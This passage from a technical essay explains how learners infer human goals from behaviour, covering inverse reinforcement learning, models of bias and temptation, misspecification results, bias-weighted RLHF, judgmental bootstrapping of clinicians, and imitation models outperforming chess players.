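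A learner could also ask the person whether an action was a mistake. The answer is good evidence in everyday life, but a complete policy already includes the person's answer to every possible question. The planner that ignores goals can produce the words "I picked up the wrong tin" as easily as the cup of coffee. To treat those words as evidence, the learner must assume that people usually tell the truth and know what they want. This assumption is very plausible, so asking helps, even though the lottery and email experiments showed that people often describe their own preferences badly.

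Another plausible assumption is that people make better choices when a problem is easy. Suppose someone declines to throw away £100, but then loses £100 by wrongly guessing whether the billionth digit of π is even. A learner that assumes optimal behaviour must infer that the person sometimes likes losing money. A learner that assumes limited computing power will infer that the person wants to keep the money and guessed wrong because the question was hard.

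A learner can also use a limit on how badly people choose. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) studies a method that is told the largest reward shortfall each of several imperfect people could have. The method keeps every reward function under which nobody exceeds their limit.

Suppose the scores for tea and coffee are never negative and add up to 1. A person has tea on 73% of mornings, and we assume that they lose at most 0.1 points a morning on average compared with always choosing the better drink. This rules out a score of 1 for coffee and 0 for tea, because the person would then lose 0.73 points a morning. Tea's score must be between about 0.43 and 0.69. Coffee could still be slightly better, but the person can't be acting against a strong preference for it.

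Adding more people who share the same reward function can only narrow the range. Kim and colleagues prove that, if their behaviour varies in the right way, the method can recover the right set of reward functions even when none of these people behaves almost optimally. But the method assumes that the declared limits are correct. If the tea drinker did strongly prefer coffee, a limit of 0.1 would rule out the true reward function.

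*More Than Irrational* (2025) describes a method that relies on a different assumption. The method infers from people's actions how imperfect memory affects their choices, but it assumes that the learner knows how the person's environment works. The observer in Biechy and colleagues' theorem would not confuse a biased person in one town with an unbiased person in another if the observer had that knowledge of the two cafés.

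### Assumptions from language models

Recent research tries to get the missing assumptions from language models, whose training text includes many human judgements about what counts as a mistake. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to training AI systems on human feedback, where people compare pairs of answers and a learner infers a reward function from their choices. The learner usually uses the same β for every comparison. Horter and colleagues instead ask a language model how likely it is that each choice reflects a cognitive bias, then lower β for the choices that seem biased so that the learner gives them less weight.

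One example is a question about Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student who cares about social justice. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than a bank teller, which can't be true because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The method gives little weight to someone's preference if they prefer the answer that makes this mistake, and more weight if they avoid the mistake, even though the question makes it an easy one to make.

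In the main test, which covered 29 kinds of bias, simulated feedback favoured the biased answer three times as often as the correct one. Before training on this feedback, the model answered correctly 42.4% of the time. Training with a fixed β lowered this to about 2%, while training with an adjusted β raised it to 67.6%.

The improvement depended heavily on how accurately the language model recognised each bias. For the 21 biases it recognised with more than 85% accuracy, the method raised the share of correct answers by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four it recognised less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point.

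The judgements also needed some human help, because for some biases the language model tended to label the correct answer as the biased one. Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find where this happened and reverse the scores. Armstrong and Mindermann show that behaviour alone cannot reveal which of two opposite explanations is right, and the labels supplied that kind of information. The researchers could write the labels because the questions had correct answers. It is much less clear who could label a preference for tea over coffee as biased, and Horter and colleagues acknowledge that reinterpreting people's stated preferences risks paternalism.

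Language models' predictions may also rest on mistaken assumptions about people. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested how several models predict choices between gambles, using a large set of human decisions. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule of always taking the gamble with the highest average payoff, compared with only 0.48 for people's actual choices.

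The same model did much better at matching how people interpret one another. When it inferred someone's preferences from their choices, its inferences correlated at 0.97 with those of human observers. But human observers also tend to assume that others are more rational than they really are. People and language models could therefore agree because they make the same error, which weakens the argument from everyday agreement. A learner that made the same assumption would sometimes mistake a bias for a goal.

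These models were from 2024, and newer ones may differ. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave language models a wide range of experiments designed to reveal human biases. More advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, but the large advanced ones often gave rational answers to questions about beliefs. These results are evidence about how the models themselves respond, but a model could reason well and still misjudge how people reason.

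A language model could rely less on assumptions by asking the person what they meant. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) gave models a plan that a person wanted a robot to follow and asked them to work out the person's unstated goals. The models tended not to ask questions unless prompted.

Some proposals also rely on assumptions about how a model represents the world. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) considers a very capable model whose internal features can be translated into a person's concepts by a linear formula. If such a translation exists, a learner could use the model to interpret the person's judgements, but the person's behaviour alone would not show whether the translation is right.

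### Replies that reject a premise

The theorem assumes that the learner has only the person's policy. Looking inside the person's head would provide more evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker game between Alice and Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards would beat Alice's hand, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls his bet. She may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that Bob is probably bluffing. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his manner, that he has the better hand.

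Alice's decision fits both explanations. If she were a computer program, though, an observer could read the code and see whether it calls when it expects to win or when it expects to lose. Brain data might similarly reveal a desire that even a complete policy table could not show, because it never affects what the person does or says. An example is a lifelong wish for sugar in their tea that someone is too embarrassed to admit.

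This reply does refute a premise, but the code settles the question about Alice only if the variable labelled as her chance of winning really represents that chance. Brains have no labels, and researchers usually interpret a pattern of brain activity by comparing it with what people do and say. They would then be relying on behaviour again to decide which activity represents a goal.

Another reply is that a learner may not need to recover a person's whole reward function. It could be useful without learning whether they would prefer a new city to resemble New York or Jakarta, as long as it learns that they don't want to die or lose control of their future. It would still need assumptions, because the theorem applies to these goals too. If someone carefully protects both feet all their life, their behaviour is also consistent with wanting to lose one and having a planner that chooses actions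 against that goal.

But the assumption that people want to keep their feet is about as safe as a normative assumption can be. It also makes the worst case less serious. If the learner avoids everything that could be disastrous and the remaining options differ by at most 0.2 points, the largest possible shortfall is 0.2, and a coin toss between two of them loses no more than 0.1 on average. That could be good enough for a cautious assistant. But to design a city better than people can, a learner would also need to know what makes one acceptable city better than another, which it doesn't need to know to avoid disasters.

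## Models of human error and what happens when they are wrong

A learner needs some error model to infer goals from behaviour, but it does not have to settle every detail in advance. It can assume that people sometimes hold false beliefs and give in to temptation, then estimate the extent of each from a person's behaviour. Researchers have worked on this idea for about ten years. They have also studied what happens when the error model is *misspecified*, meaning that it differs from how the person really chooses. The standard in this section is the person's own reward function. Researchers can't observe a real person's reward function directly, so most of the evidence comes from theory and from simulated people whose goals the researchers set.

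### Inferring goals and biases together

Evans and colleagues describe a person by what they value, what they believe, how noisily they choose, how steeply they discount the future, and whether they foresee their own temptations. Their learner first assigns equal probability to every combination of these traits within set limits. It then uses Bayes' rule to update those probabilities based on how well each combination explains the person's actions, as the model in the maze experiment did for goals alone.

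Temptation enters through *hyperbolic discounting*. A reward d steps away counts for this fraction of its full value:

1 / (1 + k × d)

The number k sets how steep the discounting is, and at k = 0 there is none. The fraction falls quickly over the first few steps and slowly after that, so something close at hand can briefly look better than something the person would prefer from a distance.

In the test, Alice is looking for lunch on a small grid of streets. The shortest way to a vegetarian café passes a doughnut shop. She sets off towards the café but ends up in the doughnut shop. Discounting could explain this. Suppose that k = 1, the doughnut is worth 6 points and the café 10. At the start, the doughnut shop is 8 steps away and the café 10, so their discounted values are 6/9 = 0.67 and 10/11 = 0.91, and Alice heads for the café. At the shop door, the doughnut is worth its full 6 points,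 while the café, still two steps away, is worth only 10/3 = 3.3. If Alice discounted by a constant percentage per step, she would prefer the same option in both places.

A learner can run this calculation backwards to infer Alice's preferences from her choices. If the doughnut is worth 6, the café must be worth more than 7.3, because Alice set out for it, and less than 18, because she didn't walk past the doughnut shop. So she probably prefers the café, even though she ate a doughnut. The main alternative explanation is that her choices are very noisy.

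Evans and colleagues call Alice *naive* because she expects to stick to her plan. Beth, a *sophisticated* person with similar tastes, predicts that she would give in, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. If that route passes a closed noodle shop, her detour could also be explained by her wanting noodles and not knowing the noodle shop was closed.

In a harder case, someone on a walk like Beth's eats at a doughnut shop twice and at the café once. The learner gave a probability of 0.59 that this person prefers the café. A learner that didn't model temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat the café visit as noise.

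The researchers then asked people to interpret the same walks. The 120 participants who already had evidence that the walker liked the café gave their highest ratings to explanations in which the walker gave in to temptation or avoided it. Without that evidence, other participants more often wrote that the walker had a false belief or simply liked where they ended up, and the learner also ranked these explanations above temptation. In the case with three walks, 54% of 50 participants thought the walker preferred the café.

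That 54% is close to the learner's 0.59, but the two numbers measure different things, and the 54% has a 7-point margin of error, so it is consistent with an even split. Agreement with human observers is also a weak standard if people overestimate one another's rationality, as Liu and colleagues found. Evans and colleagues themselves call for alternatives to this standard.

### How an assumed temptation reverses the goal

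The person in the office kitchen has tea on 73% of mornings. With β = 1, this means that tea seems better by 1 point at the moment of choice. Suppose tea is a small immediate pleasure worth 2 points, while coffee has no immediate value but clears the head an hour later. If that later benefit is worth D points, then:

2 − D / (1 + k) = 1, so D = 1 + k

| Assumed k | Value of tea | Inferred value of coffee | Inferred goal |
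|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | Tea, by 1 point |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | No preference |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | Coffee, by 1 point |

All three rows predict tea on 73% of mornings. If the last row is right, the person would lose 1 point a morning with a colleague who ignores temptation and always serves tea, but only 0.73 on average when choosing for themselves, because they have coffee 27% of the time. The colleague's error model would then lead to worse choices than the person's own.

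The learner also has to know which drink is the temptation. If coffee gave 2 points immediately and tea gave its points an hour later, k = 2 would imply that tea was worth 9 points, and the preference for tea would be much stronger than it looked.

More varied data could help distinguish the two models. Suppose the office lets people order their drinks twelve hours ahead. With k = 0, the person would still choose tea 73% of the time. With k = 2, the discounted value of tea would be 2/25 = 0.08 and that of coffee 3/27 = 0.11, so the share of tea would fall to about 49%. A few hundred advance orders would easily reveal the difference. The learner would still be assuming that the undiscounted value is what the person really wants, which is a judgement about discounting that cannot be inferred from the orders.

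### Hidden information and long plans

A learner can get someone's biases right and still misunderstand their situation. In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a person who walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes the person knew it was closed would conclude that they wanted a walk. If someone keeps forgetting their passwords, a learner that ignores forgetting might infer that they like resetting them. If a learner wrongly assumes that a person could have done something, it may infer that they strongly wanted not to do it.

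Procrastination is another case where the wrong model gives a confident wrong answer. Suppose someone has nine days to write a paper. The work takes 1 point of effort and brings a reward of 2.5 points a day later. A person who does not discount would do it on the first day. With k = 1, doing it today is worth 2.5/2 − 1 = 0.25, while planning to do it tomorrow is worth 2.5/3 − 1/2 = 0.33. A naive person therefore puts the paper off until the last day, then writes it because the choice is now between 0.25 and nothing.

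Steinhardt and Evans simulated a similar case. After the person had waited six days, a learner that allowed only for random noise gave a very high probability that the person did not care about the task. When the person did it on the last day, the learner attributed the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate returned roughly to where it had started. A learner that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never gave a high probability that the person didn't care.

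Long-term plans are also hard to infer, because a model that misses the plan can still predict most of the behavior. If someone spends 99 days on boring work to achieve something important on day 100, a model that assumes they enjoy the work will be right 99% of the time. A model that includes the plan could be right every time, but a small mistake about the details might bring it below 99%. Selecting the more accurate model would then mean selecting the wrong goal. Limited data make this worse, since companies often have short records of many people but few long records of any one person. Even a long online record might show a student reading course notes every day and leave out the exam.

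### Learning the biases from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so researchers also tried to learn them with a neural network. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a network to act as the planner, which takes an environment and a reward function and produces a policy. They could then search for the reward function that made the network behave like the person.

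Inferring a person's goals from their behaviour requires extra assumptions, because any goals can fit any behaviour. Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They then tried adding either the assumption that the learner knows the person's goals in some tasks or the assumption that the person is close to optimal. For the second, they first trained their network to plan optimally and then let it adjust to the person's behaviour.

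They tested this on simulated people moving around grids with rewards and penalties. The score was the reward a learner would earn by acting on the inferred goals, as a percentage of the maximum. Across twelve kinds of simulated people, the network averaged 89.5% when it knew some of the goals and 86.4% when it started from optimal planning. It averaged 79.7% when it assumed everyone was noisily rational and 67.0% when it assumed everyone was optimal. When it neither knew any of the goals nor started from optimal planning, it scored close to zero.

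Learning the biases helped, but the network did not plan very well. For a person who was optimal, exact planning scored 98.1% and the network scored about 87%. The researchers conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the biases, but their detailed results are more mixed.

| Simulated person | Exact calculation that assumes no bias | Network that learned the biases |
|---|---|---|
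| Optimal | 98% | 87% |
| Naive about temptation | 96% | 91% |
| Overconfident | 98% | 82% |
| Noisy but unbiased | 9% | 91% |
| Noisy and naive | 48% | 99% |

An exact calculation with the wrong error model beat the network for every biased person who did not also choose noisily, but it did very badly for most of those who did. In these grids, finding the most valuable square was often enough, and a biased person who eventually reaches that square shows which one it is. That would not help with the kitchen data, where the bias changes which drink the person ends up with.

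In a later interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, Shah mostly agreed that noisily rational choice is a reasonable default, since it allows for every action and makes better ones more likely. But Shah expected it to give wrong answers when people make systematic mistakes. Filan suggested paying people in lottery tickets to get tasks with known goals. Two tickets double the chance of winning, so they should be worth exactly twice as much as one.

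### When it is better not to learn

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much a learner could gain from being given a correct model of human error. They simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control, mostly in problems small enough for exact calculation. When the learner assumed that these people made only random errors, its inferences could be so poor that it would have done better to ignore their behaviour and keep its initial beliefs.

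For example, a learner that assumes errors are random might see a sleepy person who prefers coffee choose tea three times. The probability it assigns to the person preferring coffee would then fall from 50% to 5%.

In one simulation, a short-sighted person walks to a small nearby reward because they cannot see the larger one further away. A learner that assumes human errors are random infers that the person can't value the large reward much more than the small one.

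The error model did not have to be exact. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed noise. It could even do better when it confused two kinds of short-sightedness, one that ignores everything beyond a fixed number of steps and one that discounts steeply. But the assumed strength can be too far off. In the kitchen example, if the true k is 2, a learner that assumes 1.5 will correctly infer a preference for coffee, but one that assumes 0.5 will still infer tea.

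Chan and colleagues also found that some biases make behaviour more informative. In a driving simulation with four possible sets of goals, a driver who planned far ahead merged between two other cars whatever its goals. A short-sighted driver tried to overtake by going off the road if it cared a lot about speed, and merged if it cared less. After watching the far-sighted driver, a learner with the correct error model gave the true goals a typical probability of 25%, no better than a guess. After watching the most short-sighted driver, it gave them about 50%.

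Random error can be informative for the same reason. If someone always has tea, the learner can infer only that they prefer it, but if they have it 73% of the time, a learner that knows β can also infer how strongly they prefer it. However, the learner benefits only if it has a precise model of the error, and these results come from simulations. The driver who leaves the road gives the learner useful information, but the driver benefits only if the learner then helps.

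### How small mistakes grow

Chan and colleagues' encouraging result about approximate models does not guarantee that a small mistake in the error model causes only a small mistake about goals. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which mistakes are harmless when the learner has unlimited data. If the learner only needs to identify the best policy, it can safely assume noisily rational choice for anyone who takes the best action more often than any other, whatever the pattern of their errors. The assumption of optimal choice is not robust to any misspecification. If the learner needs to rank every policy correctly, the noisily rational model is robust only to a wrong value of β. A learner that assumes β = 1 when it is really 2 will infer differences in value twice as large as the real ones, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

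Mistakes about how much a person discounts future rewards are more dangerous. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, study exponential discounting, in which a reward counts γ times as much for each step it is delayed. They prove that if the learner's γ is even slightly wrong, the inferred reward function can be about as far from the true one as an unrelated function.

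This can happen because a bonus and a later penalty may cancel out at one value of γ but not at another. Suppose the learner assumes γ = 0.9 and considers a reward function that adds 9,000 points when someone enters the kitchen and takes away 10,000 when they leave one step later. The later loss counts for 10,000 × 0.9 = 9,000, so the bonus has no effect on behaviour and the learner can't rule out this reward function. If the person's true γ is 0.899, the loss counts for only 8,990, and every visit to the kitchen appears to be worth an extra 10 points. A learner that acted on this reward function might send the person there repeatedly. Small errors in the learner's assumptions about how the environment responds to actions can do similar damage.

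These are worst cases, which a single strange reward function can produce. A learner limited to modest rewards might never include a 10,000-point bonus, but its designers would need to be sure that the limit did not also exclude the person's real goals. Skalse and Abate leave open whether hyperbolic discounting has the same problem.

They also prove that tiny differences in behaviour can correspond to opposite goals, but this is less serious than it sounds. With β = 1, someone who has tea 50.1% of the time prefers it by 0.004 points, while someone who has it 49.9% of the time prefers coffee by the same amount. Their measure ignores the size of a preference, so by that measure these two people are complete opposites, even though serving one of them the other's favourite drink would leave that person only 0.004 points worse off.

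### People who are still learning

All these error models assume that a person's way of choosing stays the same. But someone new to a film service may try several genres before discovering that they like thrillers. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (May 2026) asked what an observer can infer from a person who is still finding out what they enjoy.

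The first assumption is only that the person improves, so that their average reward shortfall eventually falls to zero. The observer can then do nearly as well by copying the person's previous choice. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total shortfall is at most 1 point more than the person's, since it makes the same choices one step later. But the observer cannot recover the rest of the person's preferences. For example, someone who watches only thrillers might like every genre equally or hate all the others. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the observer does better than the person.

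The observer can learn more if the person makes noisily rational choices based on estimates that become accurate over time. It can take the overall frequency of each choice and apply the noisy-choice formula in reverse. For two drinks:

Estimated difference in value = (1/β) × log(share of tea / share of coffee)

Suppose a new employee spends 100 mornings choosing at random and then settles into having tea 73% of the time. With β = 1, the true difference is 1 point. The estimate would be about 0 after 100 mornings, 0.89 after 1,000 and 0.99 after 10,000. The early random choices stay in the record, but their effect on the estimate shrinks. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general limit on the error, which also covers cases where one choice affects the next.

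Their work is purely theoretical, and it assumes that the observer knows β and that the person's estimates end up correct. Biechy and colleagues' café-goer, who misperceives some meals, would break the second assumption. The observer would then recover the café-goer's distorted beliefs about the cafés.

### Adjusting β for each judgement

Skalse and Abate's result that a wrong β is harmless applies when the same β holds for every choice. Suppose tea is worth 3 points to someone, coffee 2 and cocoa 0. They choose carefully between tea and coffee (β = 2) but carelessly between coffee and cocoa (β = 0.5). A learner that assumes β = 1 for both choices would infer values of 3, 1 and 0. It would get the order right, but it would wrongly rank a machine that dispenses tea or cocoa with equal probability, worth 1.5 on average, above a certain coffee, because it values coffee at 1 instead of 2.

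Horter and colleagues, also in May 2026, tried to avoid such mistakes by adjusting β for each piece of feedback. If b is a language model's estimate of the probability that a preference is biased, then:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−s × (t − b)))

Here t is the chance of bias at which β falls to one half, and s sets how sharply it falls. With t = 0.5 and s = 10, a preference with a 10% chance of bias gets β = 0.98, and one with a 90% chance gets β = 0.02. If the learner initially scores two answers equally, each comparison moves the scores in proportion to β, so one trusted comparison can outweigh three suspect ones.

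The gains Horter and colleagues report for feedback with three biased preferences to every correct one also appeared at other ratios.

| Biased to correct preferences | Correct answers, fixed β | Correct answers, adjusted β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 to 1 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 to 1 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The method also raised accuracy with a second language model, from 45.8% before training to 60.0% after. These tests also used simulated feedback on questions with known answers.

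Lowering β also discards information. Chan and colleagues' learners could learn from biased choices because they had a model of how the bias worked. Here β never falls below zero, so the method can at most ignore a suspect choice. If it detected that the tea drinker was half asleep, it would stop counting those teas as evidence for tea, and its estimated probability that the person prefers tea would stay near 50%. To infer a preference for coffee, it would need a model of what sleepy people do, such as reach for the nearest tin, and data on what this person chose when the coffee was in front.

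## How a model can beat the person by removing random error

A learner can do better than a person whose mistakes are random, even without a model of what sleepy people do. This seems to conflict with Christiano's argument that a perfectly accurate model of a person only lets a learner imitate them, mistakes included.

The argument holds for perfect models, but a learner can deliberately use an imperfect one. It can fit a simple rule that captures the steady part of someone's behaviour and misses whatever varies from one occasion to the next. If what it misses is mostly noise, the rule will predict the person's behaviour less well than a perfect model would, but come closer to what they were trying to do. The learner still relies on an error model, but a very simple one in which departures from the rule are mistakes.

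Most of the evidence for this comes from people predicting something that researchers could check, such as a diagnosis, so "better" here mainly means predicting it more accurately. For the chess players discussed later, it means winning more games.

### Replacing clinicians with models of themselves

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) asked whether anyone could improve a professional's forecasts without knowing how any of them had turned out. For example, a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre judges how much danger each caller is in but only occasionally learns what happened. The psychologist gets bored, tired and distracted, so doesn't always judge the same information the same way. This variation can only make the forecasts less accurate, so removing it should improve them.

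The method is to record the psychologist's judgements of many callers, along with facts such as age and previous attempts, and find the weighted sum of those facts that best reproduces the judgements, without using the true outcomes. That sum then replaces the psychologist's judgement for new callers. Psychologists call this *judgmental bootstrapping*, which is unrelated to the statistical method called bootstrapping.

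Goldberg tested it on data collected by the psychologist Paul Meehl. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had judged whether each of 861 psychiatric patients was psychotic or neurotic, using only 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. Accuracy was measured by validity, the correlation between the judgements and the patients' actual diagnoses. The clinicians' average validity was 0.28, and their models' was 0.31. Of the 29 models, 25 beat the clinician they came from. The result also held for new patients. When Goldberg built each model from about a tenth of the cases and tested it on the rest, the model beat the clinician in 72% of the comparisons.

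The improvement is small, and anyone who has outcome data can do much better. A formula based on known diagnoses, which adds three of the scores and subtracts two others, reached 0.44.

### The lens model equation

An equation from research on human judgement shows when the model will win. It uses four quantities:

- Re is how well the best weighted sum of the available facts predicts the outcome.
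- Rs is how well the best weighted sum of the same facts predicts the judge.
- G is the correlation between those two weighted sums, so it measures how well the judge's weights match the ones that work.
- C is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained, in the outcome and in the judgements.

To derive the equation, split the outcome into its weighted sum and a remainder, and do the same for the judgements. If both are scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, the weighted sums have standard deviations of Re and Rs, and the remainders have √(1 − Re²) and √(1 − Rs²). Fitting the sums by regression guarantees that neither remainder correlates with any of the facts, so neither correlates with either weighted sum. The correlation between judgement and outcome therefore has just two parts, one from the sums and one from the remainders:

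Validity of the judge = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

The model is the judge's weighted sum with no remainder. This amounts to setting Rs to 1, which removes the second part:

Validity of the model = G·Re

Subtracting the first line from the second gives the model's advantage, Δ:

Δ = G·Re·(1 − Rs) − C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

The first term is the gain from applying the judge's weights consistently. The second is the loss from leaving out any useful part of the judgements that a weighted sum cannot express. For example, a clinician may correctly believe that one high score matters only when another is low.

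For Goldberg's typical clinician, G was 0.68, Re was 0.46, Rs was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The model's validity is then 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31, and its advantage is:

Δ = 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.23 − 0.08 × √(1 − 0.46²) × √(1 − 0.77²) = 0.072 − 0.045 = 0.027

So the clinicians did know something that their models missed, and losing it cancelled more than half of the gain from consistency.

The equation also shows that modelling judges cannot correct the wrong weights they give to information. If the clinicians had weighted the scores perfectly, G would have been 1 and their models would have reached 0.46. The wrong weights lowered that figure by 0.15, about five times as much as modelling gained. Goldberg quotes a warning by the psychologists Cronbach and Gleser that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information, a model of their judgements will reproduce it.

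### Why the average clinician gained nothing

Goldberg also averaged all 29 clinicians' ratings of each patient and treated the result as the judgement of a composite clinician. The composite had a validity of 0.35, and its model did slightly worse.

| | Typical clinician | Average of all 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Match of weights (G) | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Consistency (Rs) | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Useful remainder (C) | 0.08 | 0.13 |
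| Gain from consistency | 0.072 | 0.036 |
| Loss of useful remainder | 0.045 | 0.053 |
| Validity of the judgements | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Validity of the model | 0.31 | 0.33 |

Averaging the clinicians' ratings had already removed most of the random error that the model would have removed. When one clinician carelessly rated a patient too high, others were likely to have rated the same patient too low, and the errors cancelled. This left the model with half as much to gain. Averaging would also preserve any useful pattern that several clinicians noticed, and the higher value of C suggests that there were some. The model could not capture those patterns because it could only add up scores.

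The composite also beat the typical model of one clinician, 0.35 to 0.31. A model of one clinician keeps that person's peculiar weights, while averaging several clinicians' judgments lets their peculiarities offset one another. But the composite requires every clinician to judge every patient, while a model needs a clinician's time only when it is built.

### How large the gain usually is

Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, combined 35 studies covering 52 tasks and 1,110 models of individual judges. The tasks ranged from medical diagnosis to forecasting share prices. On average, the models' validity was 0.07 higher than the judges', with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.13. By the researchers' count, the models did better in 42 of the 52 tasks, although in several of those the difference rounds to zero.

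Results for single tasks ranged from −0.19 to 0.73. The largest gains came from a study in which eight students predicted other people's scores on an attitude scale. The largest losses came from a study in which clinicians and students estimated IQ from inkblot tests. The lens model equation implies that such a loss can occur only if the judges' departures from their own formula contained real information, or if the formula's predictions were negatively correlated with the true values.

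It is unclear whether experts benefit. In the main analysis, models improved on novices by 0.12 and on experts by 0.03, which is compatible with no improvement. When Kaufmann and Wittmann corrected a subset of the studies for measurement error, the overall gain rose to 0.23 and experts gained more than novices. The correction estimates what would happen with perfect measurements, which no learner has, so the uncorrected overall gain of 0.07 is probably a better guide to what a learner could achieve in practice.

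A larger analysis, Karelaia and Hogarth's *Determinants of linear judgment* (2007), found a similar average gain. Across 259 task settings, judges had an average validity of 0.55 and their models 0.64. The gain was larger when the outcome was more predictable, when the judges were less consistent and less experienced, and when researchers supplied the facts instead of leaving the judges to find them. Many of the settings were laboratory tasks with no reported value for C, which Karelaia and Hogarth assumed to be zero. That is reasonable for artificial tasks, but it means the average may overstate the gain in settings where people notice things that the researchers did not record.

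The form of the model also matters. In a study by Robert Libby, bank loan officers correctly classified 74% of firms as solvent or heading for bankruptcy, and models of the officers classified 72% correctly. Some of the financial ratios had very lopsided distributions. When Goldberg rescaled those ratios and rebuilt the models, 72% of the models beat the officers they were based on. The original models had probably failed to beat the officers because they described the officers' judgements badly, and a learner without outcome data might not have detected the problem.

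### Random weights do about as well

The usual explanation for these results is that the model extracts the judge's good policy from inconsistent behaviour. Dawes points out in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that, if this explanation is right, the judge's weights should do better than weights chosen in some other way. To test this, Dawes and Bernard Corrigan built 10,000 models with random weights for each of five data sets. They put every fact on the same scale and made each one count in the right direction, but left its importance to chance. They also tried giving every fact equal weight.

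| What the judges predicted | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Graduate students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Graduate students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings of students by their teachers | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
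| Values that a formula assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Random weights matched or beat the models of the judges in three of the five cases and came close in Goldberg's. Equal weights did best every time. In the last row, the true values came from multiplying features of the ellipses, but a plain sum still beat people who had been told the right answer after each attempt.

Weights matter so little because different weighted sums of the same facts tend to be highly correlated. Suppose two facts, X and Y, are uncorrelated and have the same spread. One judge uses X + 2Y and another uses 2X + Y, so they disagree about which fact matters more. Their totals still have a correlation of (2 + 2) / 5 = 0.8. The correlation is even higher when the facts are positively correlated, as test scores usually are.

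So the models did not need the judges' exact weights. According to Dawes, people are good at choosing which facts to look at and at knowing whether each one should raise or lower the prediction, but bad at combining them. In a study of Hodgkin's disease, pathologists examined biopsies from 193 patients, recorded several features of each and then rated how severe the disease was overall. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long patients survived, but a regression fitted to the survival times, using the features the pathologists had recorded, did predict survival. In Kaufmann and Wittmann's analysis, a model of the pathologists' own ratings did no better than the ratings themselves, which makes sense if the ratings contained hardly any valid judgement to extract.

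This weakens the case for bootstrapping as a way to learn what someone thinks. A weighted sum can outperform a person and still describe poorly how that person weighs things. When a learner is meant to recover someone's goals, such as how much they value flavour compared with caffeine, good predictions are not enough to show that its weights are right.

### Imitating many people at once

Generative models, such as language models, learn by imitating the output of many people. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) asked when such a model can outperform every person it learned from. They call this *transcendence*.

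They first prove a version of Christiano's point. Suppose that several people could each face any situation, and that the training data are equally likely to contain any one person's response to it. A model that imitates the data perfectly behaves like someone who picks one of those people at random each time and does what that person would do. Its expected score is therefore the average of theirs:

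Score of the imitator = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ) / k ≤ the highest of R₁, R₂, …, Rₖ

An average cannot be higher than its largest member, so plain imitation cannot beat the best source.

The result changes if the model always takes the most likely action instead of choosing each action as often as the people it learned from did.

| | Good move | First blunder | Second blunder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player A | 40% | 60% | 0% |
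| Player B | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| Imitation of both | 40% | 30% | 30% |

The imitator plays the good move 40% of the time, as the players do. But the good move is the most common one in their combined record, so a model that always picks the most likely move, in effect taking a vote among the players, is right every time. The same method applied to player A alone would blunder every time, because A's mistake is systematic. Combining people can therefore remove systematic errors as well as random ones, as long as different people make different errors.

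Programmers control this with a setting called *temperature*. At a temperature of 1, the model chooses each action with the probability it learned in training, and lowering the temperature shifts its choices towards the most likely action. For noisily rational choice, halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling β. A model imitating the tea drinker who has tea on 73% of mornings would serve tea on 88% of mornings at a temperature of 0.5, and on almost every morning at a temperature near zero.

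The proofs assume unlimited data. With a short record, the learner may be wrong about which action is most likely. If someone chooses the better of two options 60% of the time, the majority of five choices is right only 68% of the time, while the majority of 101 choices is right about 98% of the time.

### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory by training three neural networks on human games from the website Lichess. They used games by players rated up to 1000 for the first network, up to 1300 for the second and up to 1500 for the third. The training data contained only the written moves and results, with no board or rules. The researchers then rated the networks by having them play Stockfish, a standard chess program, at several strengths.

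At a temperature close to zero, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. At higher temperatures they lost this advantage, as the theory predicts. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform those players at any temperature.

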